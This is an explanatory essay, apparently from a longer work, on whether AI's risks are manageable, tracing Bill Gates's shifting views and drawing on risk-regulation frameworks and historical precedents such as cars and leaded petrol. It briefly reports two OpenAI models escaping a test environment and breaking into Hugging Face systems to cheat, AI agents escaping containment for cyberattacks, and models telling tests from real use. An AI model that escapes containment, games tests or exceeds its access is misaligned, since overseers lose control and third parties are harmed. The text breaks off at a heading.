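# Are AI's risks manageable, and is AI the largest change in human history?

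## Who says AI's risks are manageable, and who says AI is history's largest change?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does work people otherwise do by thinking, such as writing, translating, diagnosing illness or programming. The same people often believe both that societies can keep AI's risks within bounds, above all the risks to jobs and public information, and that AI will change human life more than any earlier technology has. Bill Gates, who cofounded Microsoft and chairs the Gates Foundation, a large health charity, has expressed each view separately at some times and both together at others.

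The best-known AI systems, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, are built on large language models. These models learn patterns from huge amounts of text, and often from pictures and sound, and then produce new material on request. Related models generate photographs, voices and film, but robots lag behind. In 2023 language models mostly answered questions and drafted prose. By late 2026 the leading ones also work as agents. Given a goal, they search the web, write and run programs, check the results and try again with little supervision. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had hacked their way out of a closed test environment. Pringle (2026) recounts in *Bill Gates fears world leaders are unprepared for 3 major AI risks* that they then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to cheat on the test.

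Economists call steam power and electricity general-purpose technologies because most of the economy came to use them, they kept improving, and they prompted further inventions. People who compare AI with electricity usually mean at least that AI is this kind of technology. In discussions of public information, misinformation means any false content, and disinformation means misinformation that someone spreads to deceive. A deepfake is audio, an image or a video that AI has made or altered and that passes for a recording of a real person or event. Disinformation can be a deepfake, but it can also be plain text.

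### Gates in 2023

In *The risks of AI are real but manageable*, a July 2023 essay on his blog Gates Notes, Gates argued that people can manage AI's risks mainly because they managed those of earlier technologies. Societies responded to car crashes with speed limits, safety standards, licences and drunk-driving laws rather than by banning cars. Personal computers and the internet also brought turbulence, but people came out better off. The essay ends on this argument from precedent, with the words "we have done it before". Gates added that AI can help contain the problems it causes, and that lawmakers can adapt old laws and pass new ones, as they did when fraud moved online.

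He discussed five groups of risks: deepfakes and misinformation, cyberattacks, job losses, biased or invented answers, and students who let AI do their writing. He was "guardedly optimistic" about deepfakes. People had eventually learned to distrust emails from a Nigerian prince promising a fortune, and he thought they could learn the same caution about video. Intel and DARPA, a US defence research agency, were working on tools to detect fakes. He expected forgers and detectors to keep overtaking each other, and he didn't expect detection to work perfectly.

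He did not think AI's effect on work would be "as dramatic as the Industrial Revolution", but he was sure it would be as big as that of the personal computer. He noted that word processors had changed office work permanently without abolishing it, and that employers and employees had adapted. He expected some workers to need support and retraining, which he saw as a job for governments and businesses. He also opposed any temporary halt to new AI developments because criminals would not stop making new tools.

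The essay covered fewer risks than its title suggests. Gates discussed only risks that were already present or soon would be, and he set aside AI that could learn any subject or task, which he thought might be a decade or a century away. He also made his judgement conditional, writing that "we need to move fast". In the last paragraph he called AI the most transformative innovation that anyone now alive will see. So he already held a mild version of the second judgement in 2023, although he considered AI a smaller change than the Industrial Revolution, at least for work.

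### Gates in 2026

By January 2026 Gates was making a stronger claim. In his annual letter, reprinted in *Read Bill Gates’s 2026 annual letter in full* (Pringle, 2026), he wrote that "Of all the things humans have ever created, AI will change society the most." He also predicted challenges "very different from past innovations" and did not repeat his 2023 comparison with cars and seat belts. He was still optimistic, but now because of people's capacity for foresight and care for others. He singled out two challenges for the coming decade, the use of AI by bad actors and disruption of the job market, and said people needed to manage both better. He considered a non-government group using freely available AI tools to design a biological weapon a greater risk than a natural pandemic. The letter is probably the clearest case of one person strongly holding both that AI's risks are manageable and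 that AI is history's largest change.

Seven months later Gates sounded quite different, partly because of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Bill Gates warns AI is more dangerous than Big Tech will admit* (2026) carried a New York Times interview in which he said that technology had truly stunned him three times. The first was in 1980, when he first saw a graphical user interface, the windows and icons that led to the modern PC. The second was in 2022, when OpenAI's leaders came to his house to show him what became ChatGPT. The third was in 2026, when he looked closely at Claude Code. Coding is the subject he knows best, and he judged that these systems were now "in a meaningful sense" better at it than he was.

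The other reason was the industry's conduct. Gates told GeekWire, a Seattle technology news site, that people in AI had for years named points at which they would stop and think hard: when AI made it easier to build a bioweapon or launch a cyberattack, when people became emotionally dependent on machines, when large numbers of jobs were lost, and when people lost control of the systems themselves. By August 2026, in his view, the industry was "crossing every single one of those thresholds". Gates had put loss of control to one side in 2023, and had once expected it to be a worry for "many years from now". He was no longer convinced that it was so far off, and he cited a podcast interview with Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety group Redwood Research.

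In *The choices we make about AI now are critical*, published on 26 August 2026, Gates (2026) wrote that even under the best circumstances, the transition to AI would be among the most turbulent times in human history. ABC News' *Bill Gates diagnoses problems with AI, but an expert questions his prescription* (2026) quotes his central premise, that "AI for the first time can replace and exceed human cognition". The three main risks he listed are that many jobs will disappear forever, that criminals and bioterrorists will be able to do more harm, and that AI companions could stunt children's development and take the place of human relationships. He included disinformation and deepfakes, which came first in the 2023 essay, under the second risk, along with fraud and surveillance. Pringle quotes Gates on preparation: "There is no plan to ease the entry into the AI era."

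Bill Gates also changed his estimate of AI's effect on work. AI would move into law, customer service, medicine, software and manufacturing "over the course of a decade rather than a few generations", according to CBS News' *Bill Gates issues stark warning about AI's impact on American jobs* (2026). He expected that, without the right policies, there would be far fewer new jobs than exist today. He was no longer persuaded by the argument from past transitions, because those were slower and left the thinking to people.

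Gates made his bluntest remark in an interview, not in the essay. He said in Axios' *Bill Gates sounds the alarm on an AI transition* that there is "a very high chance of a net negative outcome" on the current course and speed. That condition leaves open the possibility that AI can be managed. In the long extracts that the Italian newspaper Il Foglio printed as *AI and the crucial decisions that lie ahead, according to Bill Gates*, he held that the right choices would make everyone's lives better, and he proposed new institutions, new taxes and work reserved for humans. He had argued against a halt in 2023, but he now wrote that he would likely support a credible plan to slow AI worldwide, though he did not expect to see one.

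Bill Gates's warnings grew stronger through the autumn. In an NBC interview excerpted by Scribner (2026) in *Bill Gates warns AI is powerful enough to cause "a billion deaths"*, he said AI is "certainly powerful enough" to set off events that kill a billion people. He added that it is "pretty hard to get to 100%", so he was describing an unprecedented catastrophe but thought human extinction would be much harder to cause. Osmonbekov (2026), in *'A billion deaths'*, quotes him calling AI "the most dangerous thing humans have ever gone near". Constantin (2026), in *'The most dangerous thing'*, reports that he also said AI had crossed danger thresholds in biology and cyberattack early in the year, and that leaving the industry to regulate itself was "insane".

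At a conference in San Francisco on 3 December, Bill Gates said he would be stunned if any week in the next several years passed without a significant cyber event in the news. Bragg (2026), in *Bill Gates warns major cyberattacks could become a weekly reality*, compared that forecast with Gates's confidence three years earlier. Gates also rejected the idea of an "off switch" because, once power grids and cyber defences depend on AI, turning it off could cut the electricity to hospitals. According to Open Magazine's *Bill Gates warns AI race is crossing dangerous limits* (2026), he again called comparisons with earlier technological revolutions misleading because "This is a replacement for human cognition".

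### Trump, Pichai, Harari and the replies to Gates

In November 2026, the CBS programme *60 Minutes* asked US President Donald Trump whether the United States should accept AI's risks to stay ahead of China. *Trump says AI risks can be managed, signals openness to guardrails* (Reuters, 2026) paraphrases him as saying that the dangers were manageable and that he was open to working with Democrats on safeguards. He said "I don't mind guardrails", provided that they do not leave the country in "a deep second position" behind China. Two months earlier, Gates had treated Trump's view of AI as part of a wider problem. He said in CBS News' *Bill Gates says Trump's AI views point to societal blind spot* (2026) that most of society is "still not aware of how quickly it's moving".

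In April 2023 Sundar Pichai, chief executive of Google's parent company Alphabet, made the best-known comparison between AI and earlier changes, calling AI "more profound than fire or electricity or anything that we've done in the past". Prakash (2023), in *Alphabet CEO Sundar Pichai says that A.I. could be ‘more profound’*, notes that Pichai had been saying much the same since a Google town hall in 2018. There he added that fire kills people too, and that humanity learned to harness it but had to overcome its downsides. He was using the precedent argument even though he had just ranked AI above fire. In 2023 he compared the fight against deepfakes with Google's long effort to stop email spam, and said that technical fixes might not be enough without laws that punish harmful fakes.

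In *Nexus* (2024), the historian Yuval Noah Harari argues that AI is potentially more momentous than the telegraph, the printing press or even writing, because it is the first tool that can make decisions and generate ideas by itself. He does not treat disaster as certain, and he sees institutions that can find and correct their own mistakes as protection against it.

Gates's August essay drew replies within days. In *Bill Gates Has a Spotty Vision About the Future*, the technology and energy analyst Mark Mills (2026) mainly questioned Gates as a forecaster, arguing that people who invent the future have generally been poor at predicting it. By contrast, the computer scientist Oren Etzioni (2026) agreed in *Etzioni on AI* that young people are the first to lose work to AI and that it is shrinking the tax revenue behind welfare programmes, but he thought that two of Gates's three remedies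 would fail.

The MIT economist Daron Acemoglu has questioned how people describe AI's danger. *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI* (Gans, 2026) collects the debate in which he did so, which was not a reply to Gates. Acemoglu grants that current models have impressive capabilities, but suggests that in pursuing them, companies may be building "distorted intelligence" rather than superintelligence (AI far more able than people). Autonomous, goal-driven behaviour is not enough to count as intelligence in his sense, since plants and insects show it too. He thinks the dangers to watch for and the rules to adopt depend on which kind of intelligence companies are building.

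### What each claim leaves open

Whether AI's risks are manageable depends on which risks the speaker means. The 2023 essay covered risks from stolen elections to homework. Trump was answering a question about the risks of a race with China. In autumn 2026, Gates was talking mostly about pathogens and cyberattacks. A person could consistently believe that voters will learn to live with deepfakes and doubt that anyone will stop an engineered plague.

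Gates's claims also cover different periods. His comparison with the PC was about AI as it stood in 2023 and its near successors. His later warnings about jobs cover roughly ten years, and he expects robots to start competing for work in construction and hospitality by the end of this decade.

Opinions also differ on who should manage AI's risks. In 2023 Gates divided the work among governments, companies and ordinary users. Trump has previously favoured letting technology companies police themselves, an idea Gates rejected in The Philadelphia Inquirer with "No, thanks!" Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, told ABC News in June 2026 that government should have a narrow power to block the deployment of unsafe technology. Much of the change in Gates's views between 2023 and 2026 seems to concern this question. He still thinks people could bring AI's harms under control, but he has largely stopped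 expecting them to do it in time.

The claim that AI is the largest change needs a comparison and a measure, and the speakers choose different ones.

| Statement | Compared with | In what respect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gates, July 2023, on work | About equal to the PC, smaller than the Industrial Revolution | Disruption of the labour market |
| Gates, July 2023, overall | Any innovation in the lifetimes of people now living | How far it transforms things |
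| Gates, January 2026 | Everything humans have created | Change to society |
| Gates, August 2026 | Other turbulent times in human history | Upheaval during the transition |
| Pichai, 2018 and 2023 | Fire, electricity and, in 2023, all earlier human achievements | How "profound" it is |
| Harari, 2024 | The telegraph, the printing press, writing | Power to decide and to generate ideas |

These are not interchangeable. A technology could disrupt the labour market less than the Industrial Revolution did and still change daily life more, and a turbulent decade may have no lasting effect. Gates's January wording, "things humans have ever created", leaves it unclear whether fire counts, since people tamed fire but did not create it. The largest change could also be good or bad. In the August essay, AI would be "the greatest equalizer ever invented, or the worst source of injustice". The boldest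 of these statements are forecasts. Gates wrote that AI "will" change society the most, Harari says "potentially", and Pichai, asked in 2023 about a technology already in wide use, spoke of what it would be capable of "one day".

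## What does it mean to call a risk manageable?

A person who calls a risk manageable may mean that people could reduce the harm, that they will reduce it, that society would recover from it, or that the benefits outweigh it. Speakers switch between these meanings, often within one argument. In his 2023 essay, Gates cited road-safety laws as a case of people reducing a harm, but he was weighing benefits against harms when he wrote that people had come out of the PC and internet eras better off.

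Calling a risk manageable can mean that people could reduce the harm, that they will reduce it, that society could recover from it, or that the technology is worth having despite it. One of these claims can be true when another is false. A government that could curb a harm may never do so, a country can recover from an epidemic that killed thousands of its people, and a technology can be worth having even if nobody makes it safer. The claims also need different evidence. A successful trial shows that people could reduce a harm, but predicting that they will requires evidence about laws, budgets and incentives.

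Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, told Politico in October 2026 that the world "should accept some bad things happening" in exchange for broad access to AI (Linford, 2026, *Altman sets AI's harm threshold as checking moves outward*). He was weighing harms against benefits, and someone could agree with him while believing that nobody can prevent those harms. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) discuss recovery in a chapter of *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the second edition of a scientific review that governments started at a 2023 summit. They define "resilience" as a society's ability to resist, absorb, recover from and adapt to shocks. Vaccine stockpiles and offline backups are examples of measures that support it, but they found little concrete evidence on how well most such measures work against harms from AI.

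A definition strict enough to test has to combine several of these meanings. By that definition, a risk is manageable if people can keep its harm to an acceptable level, with acceptable tradeoffs, by means that someone is able and likely to use in time. The word "likely" excludes harms that people could reduce but probably won't. "Acceptable" is harder to define, and safety regulators have worked on it for decades.

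### How a safety regulator draws the line

The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety in Great Britain, published a method in 1988 for judging the risks of nuclear power stations. HSE extended the method to other hazards in *Reducing risks, protecting people* (2001), and in 2024 still presented it as the approach its inspectors use. The method sorts risks into three regions.

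HSE rules out an unacceptable risk whatever its benefits, unless someone can make the activity safer or there are exceptional reasons to keep it. It regards a broadly acceptable risk as insignificant and usually asks for no further action. Tolerable risks fall between the two, and people put up with them for a benefit such as a job or an electricity supply. A risk is tolerable only if those responsible assess it properly, keep it as low as reasonably practicable and review it periodically. They must add precautions until the next one would cost grossly more than the reduction in risk is worth.

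HSE gives rough limits for the yearly risk of death. It would normally tolerate at most 1 in 1,000 for a worker and 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public on whom others impose the risk. It considers a risk below 1 in a million broadly acceptable. For comparison, the yearly risk of death from all causes, averaged over a lifetime, is about 1 in 100. British construction workers faced a risk at work of about 1 in 21,000 in 1999/2000, well inside the tolerable region. HSE also considers the risk of an accident that kills 50 or more people at a major industrial site intolerable if analysts expect such an accident more often than once in 5,000 years.

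These numbers are guidelines, and public concern can override them. In the late 1990s, gas accidents killed about 1 in 1.5 million people a year in Great Britain, below the broadly acceptable line. HSE still took enforcement action, because some landlords were skipping cheap safety checks and leaving their tenants, often young people, to bear the risk.

These numbers are hard to apply to AI. They mostly describe the danger to one person from one workplace or site, whereas Bengio and colleagues put the number of general-purpose AI users at almost a billion. If a billion people each ran a yearly risk of 1 in a million, about 1,000 would die each year, and at 1 in 10,000, about 100,000 would. Other harms, such as lost jobs and false beliefs, can't be counted in deaths. Developers also can't yet give robust, quantified assurances that a system will avoid a particular harmful behaviour, as engineers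 in mature safety-critical industries often must. HSE's structure is more useful here than its figures because it combines an upper limit with a continuing duty to reduce whatever risk remains.

### Who decides what is acceptable?

One objection is that "acceptable" is a value judgement, and people who gain from AI will judge differently from people who lose by it. Altman asks the world to accept some harm in exchange for access to AI, which his company sells. Bengio and colleagues note that when someone uses an AI system to make sexual images of a person without consent, the victim suffers harm that the developer does not bear. Knowing that AI's total benefits exceed its total harms would be little comfort to that victim.

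HSE acknowledges that its boundaries reflect the values of the people it consults, that they change over time and may differ between peace and war, and that some people will object even to a tolerable risk. The upper limit is partly meant to protect people who lose out. It rests on the idea that every individual has a right to a certain level of protection, however much others gain. Cost-benefit analysis has no such limit, which is one reason HSE does not rely on it alone.

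People can also state a value judgement openly and argue over it. HSE's limit for disasters came from such an argument, about the industrial installations at Canvey Island on the Thames. Parliament discussed reports on the danger to people living nearby, and ministers decided that, after improvements, the risk was just tolerable. Anyone who disagreed at least knew what the ministers had decided. AI has nothing comparable yet. Some developers have begun to write down which risks they will accept, but Bengio and colleagues found no established way to validate those decisions before a model is released. Publishing a threshold won't make the losers agree to it, but it lets them see who chose it and challenge the reasons.

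### Five tests

An agreed limit on harm is of little use if nobody can keep the harm below it. The legal scholar Edward Parson argues in *Social Control of Technological Risks* that to control a technology's risks, society needs knowledge of the risks and their causes, and the capacity to act, which includes technical skill, legal authority and political support. Dividing these requirements into parts, and adding time and repair, gives five tests of whether a risk is manageable.

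1. People can measure the harm. Otherwise nobody can tell whether it is above or below the limit.
2. A countermeasure works, in ordinary use as well as in trials.
3. Someone has both the power and the motive to use it.
4. It can arrive in time, before the harm outgrows it.
5. People can repair the failures that still occur.

Motive is a common weak point. Parson observes that an innovation's benefits tend to be immediate and go to particular people, while its harms tend to be delayed and spread across society. Competition makes this worse in AI, because a company that holds back a model for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious rival. In September 2026, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, told the UN Security Council that the leading companies admit their products pose catastrophic risks, have no convincing technical solutions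 and say they are locked in a race (*Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*). If he is right, those risks currently fail the tests of countermeasure and motive. Bengio was urging governments to act, and his claim is about catastrophic risks, so we can conclude little from it about jobs or deepfakes.

Repair matters most when it is unclear whether a risk passes the other tests. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, so that anyone can download and run it. They can't recall the copies if the model later proves dangerous. HSE faces a similar problem with asbestos, because a ban on new use leaves the material in existing buildings, and someone has to remove it before demolition.

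A risk that is likely to pass each test separately may still be more likely than not to fail at least one. Suppose that measurement, countermeasure, motive and timing each have an 80% chance of working out, independently. The chance that all four work out is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. In practice, success on one test probably makes success on another somewhat more likely, since a harm that people can measure is easier to legislate against, and this would raise the figure. Strength on one test can also make up for weakness on another. Parson points to nuclear power and civil aviation, where analysts cannot calculate the chance of a disaster precisely, but a limited number of competent organisations run the systems with several layers of safeguards.

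### Acting early or acting late

In 1980, David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, explained why it is difficult to time the control of a technology. When a technology is new, people can change it easily, but they don't know enough about its effects to justify the changes. By the time they do know, control has become slow and expensive, because other technologies depend on it and the people who profit from it resist change. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, recounts Collingridge's example of the car, whose design was easy to alter in 1908, when nobody could foresee the air pollution it would cause.

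Collingridge's own answer was to prefer decisions whose mistakes people can discover quickly and undo easily. Genus and Stirling, in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that later writers often cite the dilemma but seldom engage closely with his work. They point to neglected remedies, such as keeping several technical options open and preferring many small units to a few large ones. The AI industry has largely done the opposite. Hospitals, banks and schools now use applications built on a few models, so a single fault can spread to all of them.

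Croy objects that flexibility costs money, and that people who can predict nothing cannot know how much of it to buy. He also doubts that the choice is so stark, because prediction improves by degrees. In 1990, the effects of electric cars were much easier to forecast than those of the car had been in 1908. Parson agrees that experience refutes the extreme version of the dilemma. Regulators have often controlled new technologies that cause harm in a familiar way, for example by emitting a known pollutant. By that reasoning, fraud with a cloned voice should be easier to control than an AI agent that escapes from a test. But Parson lists AI among the harder cases, because the name covers many different activities, and broad rules may restrict harmless uses and miss dangerous ones.

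The "evidence dilemma" described by Bengio and colleagues is close to Collingridge's. Governments that act before the evidence is clear may entrench rules that don't work or do harm, but waiting leaves society exposed. Collingridge worried mainly that control would become expensive, whereas Bengio and colleagues put more weight on the harm that occurs while governments wait. A United Nations scientific panel restated the dilemma in July 2026, warning that clear evidence may come too late to act on, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026).

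The International AI Safety Report has had the same difficulty. Its first edition appeared in January 2025, and its leaders issued an interim update later that year because the field was moving too fast for a yearly report, as Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explain in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*. The February 2026 edition judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control, in which AI operates outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. In September, Bengio told the Security Council that AI agents had escaped their containment and launched coordinated cyberattacks. The evidence had changed within seven months, whether or not those incidents meet the February definition, while major laws typically take years.

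If a harm doubles every year and a law takes three years to come into force, the harm will be 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 times as large by then. In general, it grows by a factor of 2^(L/D), where L is the delay and D is the doubling time.

| Time the harm takes to double | Size after a 1-year delay | Size after a 3-year delay | Size after a 5-year delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 months | 4 times | 64 times | 1,024 times |
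| 1 year | 2 times | 8 times | 32 times |
| 2 years | 1.4 times | 2.8 times | 5.7 times |
| 5 years | 1.1 times | 1.5 times | 2 times |

In the eightfold case, the law would have to remove 87.5% of the harm to bring it back to its starting level. A law that removed 80% would leave 1.6 times the original harm. If the remaining harm kept doubling every year, it would return to its peak in about two years and four months. The harm done during the three years of waiting would also equal ten years of harm at the original rate.

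If a harm doubles every five years, a three-year delay does much less damage, and lawmakers may do better to spend the time getting the law right. Few harms double for long, because eventually there are no new victims left or people adapt. Some countermeasures also need no law. For example, a bank can change how it checks a caller's identity in far less than three years. But the true delay includes the time needed to notice the harm and agree on its cause. AI's abilities may also grow faster or slower than the harm it does, so the doubling time of one is a poor guide to the other.

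### What would count against a claim of manageability?

Someone who calls a risk manageable has to name the harm, the measure, the acceptable level, the people who will act and the date to make the claim testable. For example, someone might forecast that banks will keep yearly losses from cloned-voice fraud below a stated sum until the end of 2028. The forecast is wrong if losses pass that sum and stay above it after the banks have adopted their defences.

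Other observations would weaken the claim sooner. A detector might work well in trials but badly in ordinary use. New rules might repeatedly arrive after the harm had doubled several times, or failures might cause irreversible damage. People with the power to act might keep choosing not to, which is roughly Gates's complaint that AI companies are crossing thresholds they had named themselves. Test results can also count against pessimism, for instance if a harm falls in countries that adopt a countermeasure but keeps rising in similar countries that don't.

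Gates's 2023 judgement that AI's risks are manageable was conditional on people moving fast, so slow action by governments does not prove him wrong about what was possible. It is, however, evidence against the claim that governments are likely to act in time.

Years without a rare catastrophe are weak evidence that the risk is low. Suppose a disaster has a 1 in 5,000 chance of happening each year, which is HSE's limit for an accident that kills 50 people. The chance of 40 years without one is 99.2%. If the true risk were ten times higher, well into the intolerable region, the chance would still be 92.3%. Parson makes the same point about low death tolls, and gives more weight to what operators learn from a range of smaller failures. For AI, the record of such failures is still limited. Bengio and colleagues found too little incident reporting to judge how well current safeguards reduce risk,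 and warned that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use, so testers may miss dangerous abilities before release.

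## Does success with earlier technologies show that AI can be managed?

When he argued in 2023 that "we have done it before", Gates also had pocket calculators in mind, which some teachers had feared would stop children learning arithmetic. Set out in steps, this precedent argument runs as follows:

1. Earlier technologies, such as the car and the internet, brought serious new risks.
2. People reduced those risks to an acceptable level with laws, technical fixes and new habits.
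3. AI resembles those technologies in the respects that made this possible.
4. So people can probably reduce AI's risks to an acceptable level too.

Hardly anyone disputes the first premise. The second is a historical claim, and the records support it much better for some technologies than for others. People who use the argument seldom state the third premise, although the conclusion depends on it.

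### When does a likeness support a prediction?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) explains the philosopher Paul Bartha's two conditions for a good argument from analogy. First, the features the two cases share must be clearly connected to the outcome in the old case. Second, there must be reason to think the same connection could hold in the new case, with no critical difference to break it.

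Counting the similarities between AI and earlier technologies is not enough to show that AI can be managed, because some similarities are evidence against it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of microbes found in frozen Antarctic lakes, which suggest that simple life might exist on Mars. Mars today resembles Antarctica more than it did 3.5 billion years ago, when it was warmer, but the resemblance is extreme cold, which makes life less likely. Similarly, AI resembles the internet in how fast it spreads, and fast spread makes a technology harder to control.

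Car safety is a useful precedent for some of AI's risks but nearly useless for others. Several things probably helped people make cars safer: crashes were easy to see and count, each one killed only a few people, the police could usually find the driver, and cars changed slowly enough for the law to catch up. Fraud with a cloned voice shares most of these features, although the culprit is harder to find. An engineered plague shares almost none of them, since the first one could kill millions before anyone had learned from it.

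Estimating a probability is also difficult because the probability of an event can change with how one classifies it, as the philosopher Alan Hájek describes in *The reference class problem is your problem too*. He argues that versions of this problem affect several definitions of probability, including probability as a degree of belief, and not just the frequency definition with which people usually associate it. So a forecaster can't avoid the problem by saying that a number is only a personal judgement.

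A rough calculation shows how much the choice of class matters. Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for estimating a probability from a short record, gives a probability of 1/(n + 2) that the next case will be a disaster after n cases without one. It assumes that, before seeing any cases, we considered every possible disaster rate equally likely. A disaster here means the death of at least 1% of humanity. The number of cases in each class below is only illustrative.

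| Class to which AI might belong | Cases so far without a disaster | Estimate for AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Major inventions | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| Technologies that changed the whole economy | 20 | 4.5% |
| Technologies that could kill a billion people | 2 | 25% |
| Technologies that can replace human thought | 0 | 50% |

None of these figures is a forecast, and the 50% in the last row reflects a lack of evidence, not evidence of danger. If Gates is right about AI, it belongs to all four classes, and the historical record does not show which one to use. The 2025 paper *Resolving the reference class problem at scale* argues that statistical tools can reduce this problem for someone making a great many predictions at once, but cannot solve it for an individual case. An insurer with a million drivers can check which classification predicts best, but nobody can do that for the arrival of AI because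 it happens only once.

### Cars

The car is Gates's leading example and has unusually good records. US federal figures give road deaths both in total and per mile driven.

| Year | Deaths | Deaths per 100 million miles |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1921 | 13,253 | 24.1 |
| 1937 | 37,819 | 14.0 |
| 1966 | 50,894 | 5.5 |
| 1972 | 54,589 | 4.3 |
| 2014 | 32,744 | 1.08 |
| 2025 | 36,640 | 1.10 |

Between 1921 and 2025, US traffic deaths per mile driven fell by about 95%. But Americans drove about 60 times as far in 2025, so nearly three times as many people died. At the 1921 rate, about 800,000 would have died in 2025. The 2025 total comes from *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025*, published by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal road-safety regulator. The agency's 2025 rate is the second lowest since its series began in 1975, but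 it is no lower than the 2014 rate.

Safety rules for cars came slowly. Connecticut set a statewide speed limit in 1901, and New York outlawed drunk driving in 1910. South Dakota did not require a driving licence until 1954. Congress first gave the federal government power to set safety standards for cars in 1966. When President Lyndon Johnson signed the law, he said that more than 1.5 million Americans had died on the roads that century. New cars had to have seat belts from 1968, but no state made adults wear them until New York did in 1984. Airbags became compulsory in new cars only in the late 1990s. Gates compared the AI of 2023 to the uncertain times "before speed limits and seat belts", but the seat belt requirement for new cars came 67 years after Connecticut's speed limit.

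By 2024, road crashes had killed about four million Americans. Is that successful management? An American's risk of dying on the road in 2025 was about 1 in 9,300, slightly above HSE's limit of 1 in 10,000 for a risk that others impose. Drivers accept part of this risk themselves, so the comparison is somewhat harsh. The risk in Great Britain is about 1 in 40,000. American governments could probably have prevented many more deaths with measures already used elsewhere, but they chose not to adopt them.

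It is also unclear how much of the improvement the rules produced. The death rate per mile had fallen by 77% before the 1966 law, as roads, medical care and driving habits improved. The economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that drivers responded to safer cars by driving less carefully, cancelling out the benefit. Later research has mostly found that less careful driving had a smaller effect. Charles Kahane of NHTSA estimated in 2015 that vehicle safety technologies, many of them required by federal rules, had saved about 613,000 lives since 1960. The car therefore supports the second premise if an "acceptable" outcome can involve a very large number of deaths and take most of a century to reach.

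### Factories and the China shock

The Industrial Revolution made Britain far richer, but most workers waited a long time for their share. In his 2009 article *Engels' Pause*, the economic historian Robert Allen compared estimates of output per worker with estimates of real wages (wages adjusted for prices).

| Period | Growth in output per worker | Growth in real wages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1780–1840 | 46% | 12% |
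| 1840–1900 | 90% | 123% |

Allen argues that the new machines raised the demand for capital, so profits took a growing share of income, and that wages caught up once factory owners had reinvested enough of those profits. The size of the lag is disputed. Gregory Clark, another economic historian, estimates faster wage growth before 1840 than Allen does. By Allen's figures, someone who started work in 1780 could have spent a whole career waiting for gains that mostly went to their grandchildren. People did "come out better off", as Gates says of later transitions, but they were largely not the people who had worked through the lag.

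Governments today have unemployment insurance, retraining schemes and far better statistics. The "China shock", the surge of Chinese imports into the United States after about 1990, shows how one such government coped with rapid job losses. In *The China Syndrome* (2013), the economists David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson divided the country into 722 local labour markets and compared those whose industries competed heavily with Chinese goods to those whose industries did not. Changes in American demand could also have affected imports, so the economists used the growth of Chinese sales to eight other rich countries to isolate the part of the surge caused by changes in China.

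"The China Syndrome", a 2013 paper, attributed about a quarter of the fall in US manufacturing employment between 1990 and 2007 to Chinese competition. The places hit hardest also had higher unemployment, lower wages and more people on disability benefits. For each extra $1,000 of Chinese imports per worker, government benefits rose by about $58 per resident. Only 23 cents of that came from the programme Congress had created in 1962 specifically to help workers displaced by trade.

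In a 2025 study, *Places versus People*, the three economists and two colleagues revisited these places using records of individual workers up to 2019. Total employment in the affected areas more than recovered after 2010, but the new jobs were mostly in lower-paid services such as health care, retail and hospitality, and they went largely to people who had been too young to work when the shock came. Few of the original factory workers recovered what they had lost. Americans as a whole probably gained from cheaper goods, so one could call the episode a success on average, but in 2023 Gates named the decline of US manufacturing as the kind of disruption that governments and businesses should avoid with AI.

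The shock came from trade and hit a sector with about a tenth of American jobs. It is still a worrying precedent for AI because the United States was rich, had seen job losses before and had a programme ready.

### Lead, ozone and nuclear weapons

Leaded petrol is a clearer failure. In 1921 Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, discovered that a lead compound stopped engines from knocking, and petrol stations began selling petrol containing it in 1923. More than a dozen workers at the plants that made the compound soon died of lead poisoning. At a government conference in 1925, the physiologist Yandell Henderson warned that the public would be poisoned so gradually that leaded petrol would be in nearly universal use before anyone recognised the danger. A committee then found no good grounds for a ban, and sales resumed.

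For the next 40 years, the lead industry paid for most of the research on whether its product was safe. The United States began reducing the lead in petrol in the 1970s and banned leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021. Michael McFarland, Matt Hauer and Aaron Reuben estimated in 2022 that lead exposure, mostly from petrol, had lowered the IQs of Americans alive in 2015 by a total of 824 million points, or about 2.6 points per person.

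A substitute for lead existed from the start, since alcohol also prevents knocking, but no regulator had the motive to insist on it. Counting lead as a success because governments eventually banned it would make the second premise impossible to refute, since by that standard no technology could count as a failure while people were still working on the problem.

Governments acted much faster to protect the ozone layer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs, gases used in spray cans and refrigerators, could destroy the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet light. Countries agreed in the 1987 Montreal Protocol to cut CFC production, and scientists now expect the layer to recover over most of the world by about 2040. But CFCs came from a handful of large producers that could sell substitutes, and neither condition holds for an AI model that anyone can download.

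Gates also treated nuclear weapons as a precedent. In 2023, he credited the non-proliferation regime, the treaties and inspections meant to limit the spread of these weapons, with preventing all-out nuclear war. The regime probably did help limit their spread. President John F. Kennedy feared in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, and in 2026 only nine do. But the United States and the Soviet Union had nuclear weapons before the regime existed, and most historians attribute the absence of war between them to mutual fear, careful diplomacy or luck.

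It is hard to rule out luck as the reason there has been no nuclear war since 1945. In September 1983 a Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, had to decide whether a satellite warning of American missiles was real, and he correctly reported it as a false alarm. The chance of avoiding nuclear war for the 81 years since 1945 would be 44% if the annual risk were 1%, and 92% if it were 0.1%. Avoiding nuclear war for that long is therefore only about twice as likely at the lower risk, even though the higher risk is ten times as great.

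### Which cases do people remember?

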